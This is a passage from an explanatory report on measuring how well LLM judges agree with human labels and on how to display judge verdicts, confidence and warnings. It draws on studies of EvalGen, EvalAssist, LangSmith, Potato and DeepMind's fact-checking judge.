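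Nine practitioners who build products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. When asked whether the checks matched their own marks, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.8. The ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". For example, two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of them sometimes marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

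Because of criteria drift, an agreement figure may measure how well the judge matches labels that the developer no longer agrees with. A tool could store the version of the criteria with each label and list the affected labels for review when a criterion changes.

When the nine participants inspected results for outputs they had not marked, eight looked at outputs that a check had failed. Only one went through the results row by row to see whether the checks had missed anything. A display that puts a random sample of passes next to the fails would make missed errors easier to find.

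IBM's EvalAssist lets users write a criterion and try it on a few examples before applying it to a whole dataset. Each row of the results shows the verdict the user expected, the judge's verdict, whether they agree, and a short explanation (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, *EvalAssist*, 2025). The program also runs each evaluation a second time with the options in a different order, and flags the row in red if the verdict changes. These flags are useful, but some will be due to random variation rather than the order.

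Their example shows why row-by-row agreement is not enough. The judge fails all four summaries of a news article, while the user expected one to pass. The judge and the user agree on three of the four rows, but κ is 0 because the judge gave every summary the same verdict.

More than 700 people at IBM had used EvalAssist by 2025, and users valued its bias flags. In a study by Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024), 15 practitioners ran 131 evaluations in EvalAssist and found the judge's explanations more helpful when it graded single answers than when it compared pairs. This is evidence of what practitioners like, which may differ from what helps them find errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which users who saw answers in isolation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

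Several commercial and open-source tools use much the same display. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* describes a feature of its testing platform LangSmith that shows an "alignment score", puts human and judge scores side by side, and sorts them to make disagreements easy to find. The feature also saves a baseline score, so developers can see whether a new prompt is better than the old one. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment* documents a similar feature in Potato, a free annotation tool, that reports κ, the four counts and a list of disagreements.

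Potato's documentation calls it standard practice to collect 100 to 200 labels and refine the rubric until κ is high. The final κ will be too optimistic unless the developer measures it on labels that weren't used to refine the rubric. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score about 86% on 100 labels by luck. A tool should therefore show how many versions the developer has tried, and separately show the score on labels that weren't used for refinement.

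Potato can also show the judge's verdict beside the human label during annotation, along with a running κ. This option is best left off when the labels are meant to test the judge, because annotators who adopt the judge's verdicts will inflate κ.

Databricks, a data-processing company, makes the stronger claim in *Align LLM judges with human feedback* that its procedure improves agreement with people "by 30 to 50 percent". The figure is the company's own, and it is ambiguous. A judge that starts at 60% agreement would reach 78% if the 30% is relative, or 90% if it means percentage points. A developer would learn more from the four counts before and after the procedure.

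### Leaderboards for readers

A leaderboard that ranks systems by raw pass rate can put them in the wrong order. In the earlier comparison of two models, the judge was more lenient towards model B. With 200 labels for each model, a leaderboard could show:

| Model | Raw pass rate | Accuracy after PPI++ correction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% ± 6 points | 1–2 |
| B | 66% | 47% ± 6 points | 1–2 |

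After correction B is 3 points behind, with a margin of about 8, so the models should share a rank.

Readers also need the interval for the difference between two systems' scores, because separate error bars are easy to misread. If one system scored 50% ± 6 points and another scored 60% ± 6 on independent samples, the margin for the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the 10-point lead would be statistically significant. Many readers would still conclude that the systems might be equally good, because the error bars overlap.

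The corrected column is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. If evaluators labelled only one system's answers and applied its error rates to the others, the leaderboard should have a note next to the scores, because using one system's error rates for the others reversed the ranking of two models on MMLU-Pro.

### What people do with displayed confidence

The obvious way to help someone decide whether to trust a single verdict is to show how likely it is to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with a model that predicted incomes. They recruited 72 participants online, and each judged whether 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the model's.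 They earned 5 cents for each right decision and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, stated as how often it was correct on similar people ("N times out of 10").

Participants who saw the confidence figures relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it slightly less when it was below 60%. Those who did not see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The figures therefore improved trust calibration, the match between people's reliance and the model's chance of being right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

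The likely reason is that participants had no better alternative to the model's prediction. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. On average, they would have done best by always taking the model's prediction. A confidence figure can improve a decision only if it sometimes leads the user to a better alternative, such as an expert or a source to check. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

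In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The participants saw the model's explanation but not its confidence, and they generally overestimated that likelihood. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.60 (0.50 is chance), compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

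The models then produced explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by selecting the cases in which the two matched. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' accuracy did not improve when they had to answer the questions themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

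Both studies concerned a model's own predictions or answers, so applying them to judges is an inference.

#### A direct test with a judge

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to display an actual judge's verdicts. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a judge that searches the web and decides whether a sentence written by a language model is accurate. It checks each sentence 50 times, and its confidence is the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the judge was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time.

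On the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was instead more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the judge's 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same data, so this result probably slightly overstates the gain.

They then tested whether the human raters did better on these doubtful sentences with help from the judge. About 72 people took part in each of ten conditions, which differed in how much of the judge's work the raters saw. The table shows how often individual raters were right:

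| What raters saw | Judge's verdict was right | Judge's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The fullest displays helped most when the judge was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no significant gain overall. Showing the evidence without the verdict raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The partial figures in the first row imply about 67% rather than 69.3%, so the gain could be somewhat larger.)

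Displaying confidence did not prevent over-reliance. When the judge was wrong, raters who saw only its verdict and confidence (for example, "low (65%)") also did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw the verdict alone did worse too, but the difference was not quite significant. The two results are too close to show that adding confidence did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

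These results cover only sentences the judge was unsure about. People may use a display differently when most of the verdicts they see are right.

### A display for one verdict

In the 200-answer example, a user has just received a pass. The display could look like this for two of the tasks:

| | Factual question | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass | Pass |
| Chance that it is right | About 85% | About half |
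| Labels behind this figure | 44 passes, 38 of them right | 30 passes, 16 of them right |
| Plausible range | 73% to 94% | 36% to 70% |
| Warning | None | This judge passed 14 of 20 wrong proofs in testing |
| Next step | Accept, or request a check | Send to a mathematician |
| Tested | August 2026, prompt 3, rubric 2 | August 2026, prompt 3, rubric 2 |

The figures count only pass verdicts, because pass and fail verdicts on the same task can differ in reliability. On factual questions, 34 of 36 fail verdicts (94%) were correct.

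With such a figure, users can weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a check. Suppose a check costs $20 and always finds a mistake, while accepting a wrong answer costs $100. Checking then saves money on average when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. A pass on a factual question is wrong about 14% of the time, so accepting it costs less on average than checking it. Of 46 passes on summaries, 10 (about 22%) were wrong, so a summary that passes is worth checking.

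The figures assume that about half of the answers are correct, as in the labelled sample. If the user's system gets 80% of its proofs right and the judge's error rates stay the same, a pass is right 82% of the time, but the user could have been 80% confident without the judge. If the system also gets 80% of factual questions right, a pass on one of those is right 96% of the time. A display that gives the chance that the answer is correct before and after the verdict ("80% before, 82% after") shows users that the judge adds almost nothing on proofs.

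A human reviewer is more accurate than the judge on these proofs. Two experts agree on 75% of them, so if they make independent mistakes equally often, each is right about 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the judge.

### Percentages, counts and colours

The experiments used three formats. Zhang and colleagues gave a frequency out of ten, reasoning that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Jain and colleagues combined a word with a rounded percentage, and Steyvers and colleagues used words alone. No experiment compared formats, so the following preferences are inferences from what each format leaves out.

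A percentage is compact and makes tasks easy to compare, but it hides the sample size. A score of 55% could come from 40 proofs or 4,000. A percentage can also look more precise than it is. If 16 of 30 is reported as 53.3%, changing a single label would move the figure by more than three points. Rounding to the nearest 5% is usually precise enough.

A count such as "22 of 40" gives both the rate and the amount of evidence, but it has to be a real count. The "N times out of 10" in the income experiment was a rounded probability, which a user could mistake for the result of a test on ten cases. Counts with different totals, such as 38 of 44 and 72 of 80, are also hard to compare at a glance, so a rounded percentage followed by the count seems the best default.

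Colours are quick to read, but they hide the threshold and exaggerate small differences. If green starts at 80%, a pass on a factual question (86%) is green and a pass on a summary (78%) is amber. The plausible ranges, 73% to 94% and 64% to 88%, overlap so much that the labels hardly justify different colours. A single threshold also can't suit both users whose mistakes cost $100 and users whose mistakes cost $10,000. Colour works better for facts that need no threshold, such as EvalAssist's red flag for a verdict that changed. It should come with a word for people who can't tell red from green.

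More detailed figures can be less trustworthy than coarse ones because they rest on fewer cases. The judge failed only ten proofs in the sample and was right on six, so the plausible range for the accuracy of its fail verdicts is 31% to 83%. Splitting those ten by the judge's confidence would leave about five in each group. An evaluator in that position should show the figure for the combined group and say which verdicts it covers.

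### Warnings that change little

Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the judge's work could be misleading and its verdict wrong, but the raters still relied on the judge too much.

*PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. 26 people used an interface that matched the claims in a language model's answers about scientific papers with evidence. They reported trusting the model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. The study could have missed a small change with so few people, but it shows that a drop in stated trust is weak evidence that a warning works.

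A warning can also make people more cautious about all verdicts, including the right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a comparison of several interventions that reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. Suppose users of the judge in the example normally accept 32 of its 40 wrong verdicts and 152 of its 160 right ones. After a general warning, they accept 28 of the wrong verdicts and 144 of the right ones. The warning prevented 4 mistakes but led to 8 unnecessary checks. That may be worthwhile, but users are no better at telling which verdicts are wrong.

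Warning only about proofs should work better, since proofs are 20% of the answers but account for 18 of the 40 wrong verdicts. Changing the default, such as by sending every proof to a reviewer unless the user objects, would probably help more than a warning because it doesn't rely on the user reading anything. The warning can be tested by giving users answers with known labels and counting how many right and wrong verdicts they accept with and without it.

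### When to withhold the verdict

A verdict is most worth hiding when it contains little information. In the example, a pass raises the chance that a proof is correct from 50% to 53%. A reviewer gains almost nothing from seeing it and may be misled, as the raters in the DeepMind experiment were. It would be better to show the reviewer only the proof and any evidence the judge has gathered, such as a reference to the theorem it relied on.

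Withholding verdicts can also make raters less accurate. When DeepMind's judge was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the evidence. An evaluator can therefore show the verdict on tasks where the judge is right on nearly all the answers and withhold it on the others.

A compromise is to show the verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The reviewer can then recheck any answer where the verdict differs from their decision. For proofs this would add a lot of work, because the verdict would differ from even a perfect reviewer's decision 45% of the time.

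Whatever the rule for withholding verdicts, the display should distinguish "withheld because this judge is unreliable on proofs" from "not yet graded". Otherwise users may mistake a blank for a technical fault, or assume that an answer not marked as a fail has passed.

### Figures that outlive their evidence

One practitioner who tried EvalGen asked how to maintain evaluations over time and whether that meant repeating the whole process. A badge reading "validated against experts" makes this problem worse because it stays on the page after the judge has changed.

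The display program can prevent some of this by storing the model version, prompt and rubric that the evaluators tested. If any of them differs from the current one, the program should replace the figure with "not tested in this version". This check can't detect an unannounced update by the provider or a change in the answers being graded, so the figure also needs an expiry date, based on how often the graded systems change. A team that releases a new system every week has much less reason to trust an August figure in October than a team whose system has stayed the same.

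Test results for a display can also go out of date as raters gain practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the evidence no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly worse than giving them no help. Practice may also explain part of the gain reported earlier. Combining the judge with raters who saw the evidence had brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, but some of those raters had taken part before. Combining it later with practised raters who saw none of its work brought accuracy to 90.3%. A team that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they are experienced.
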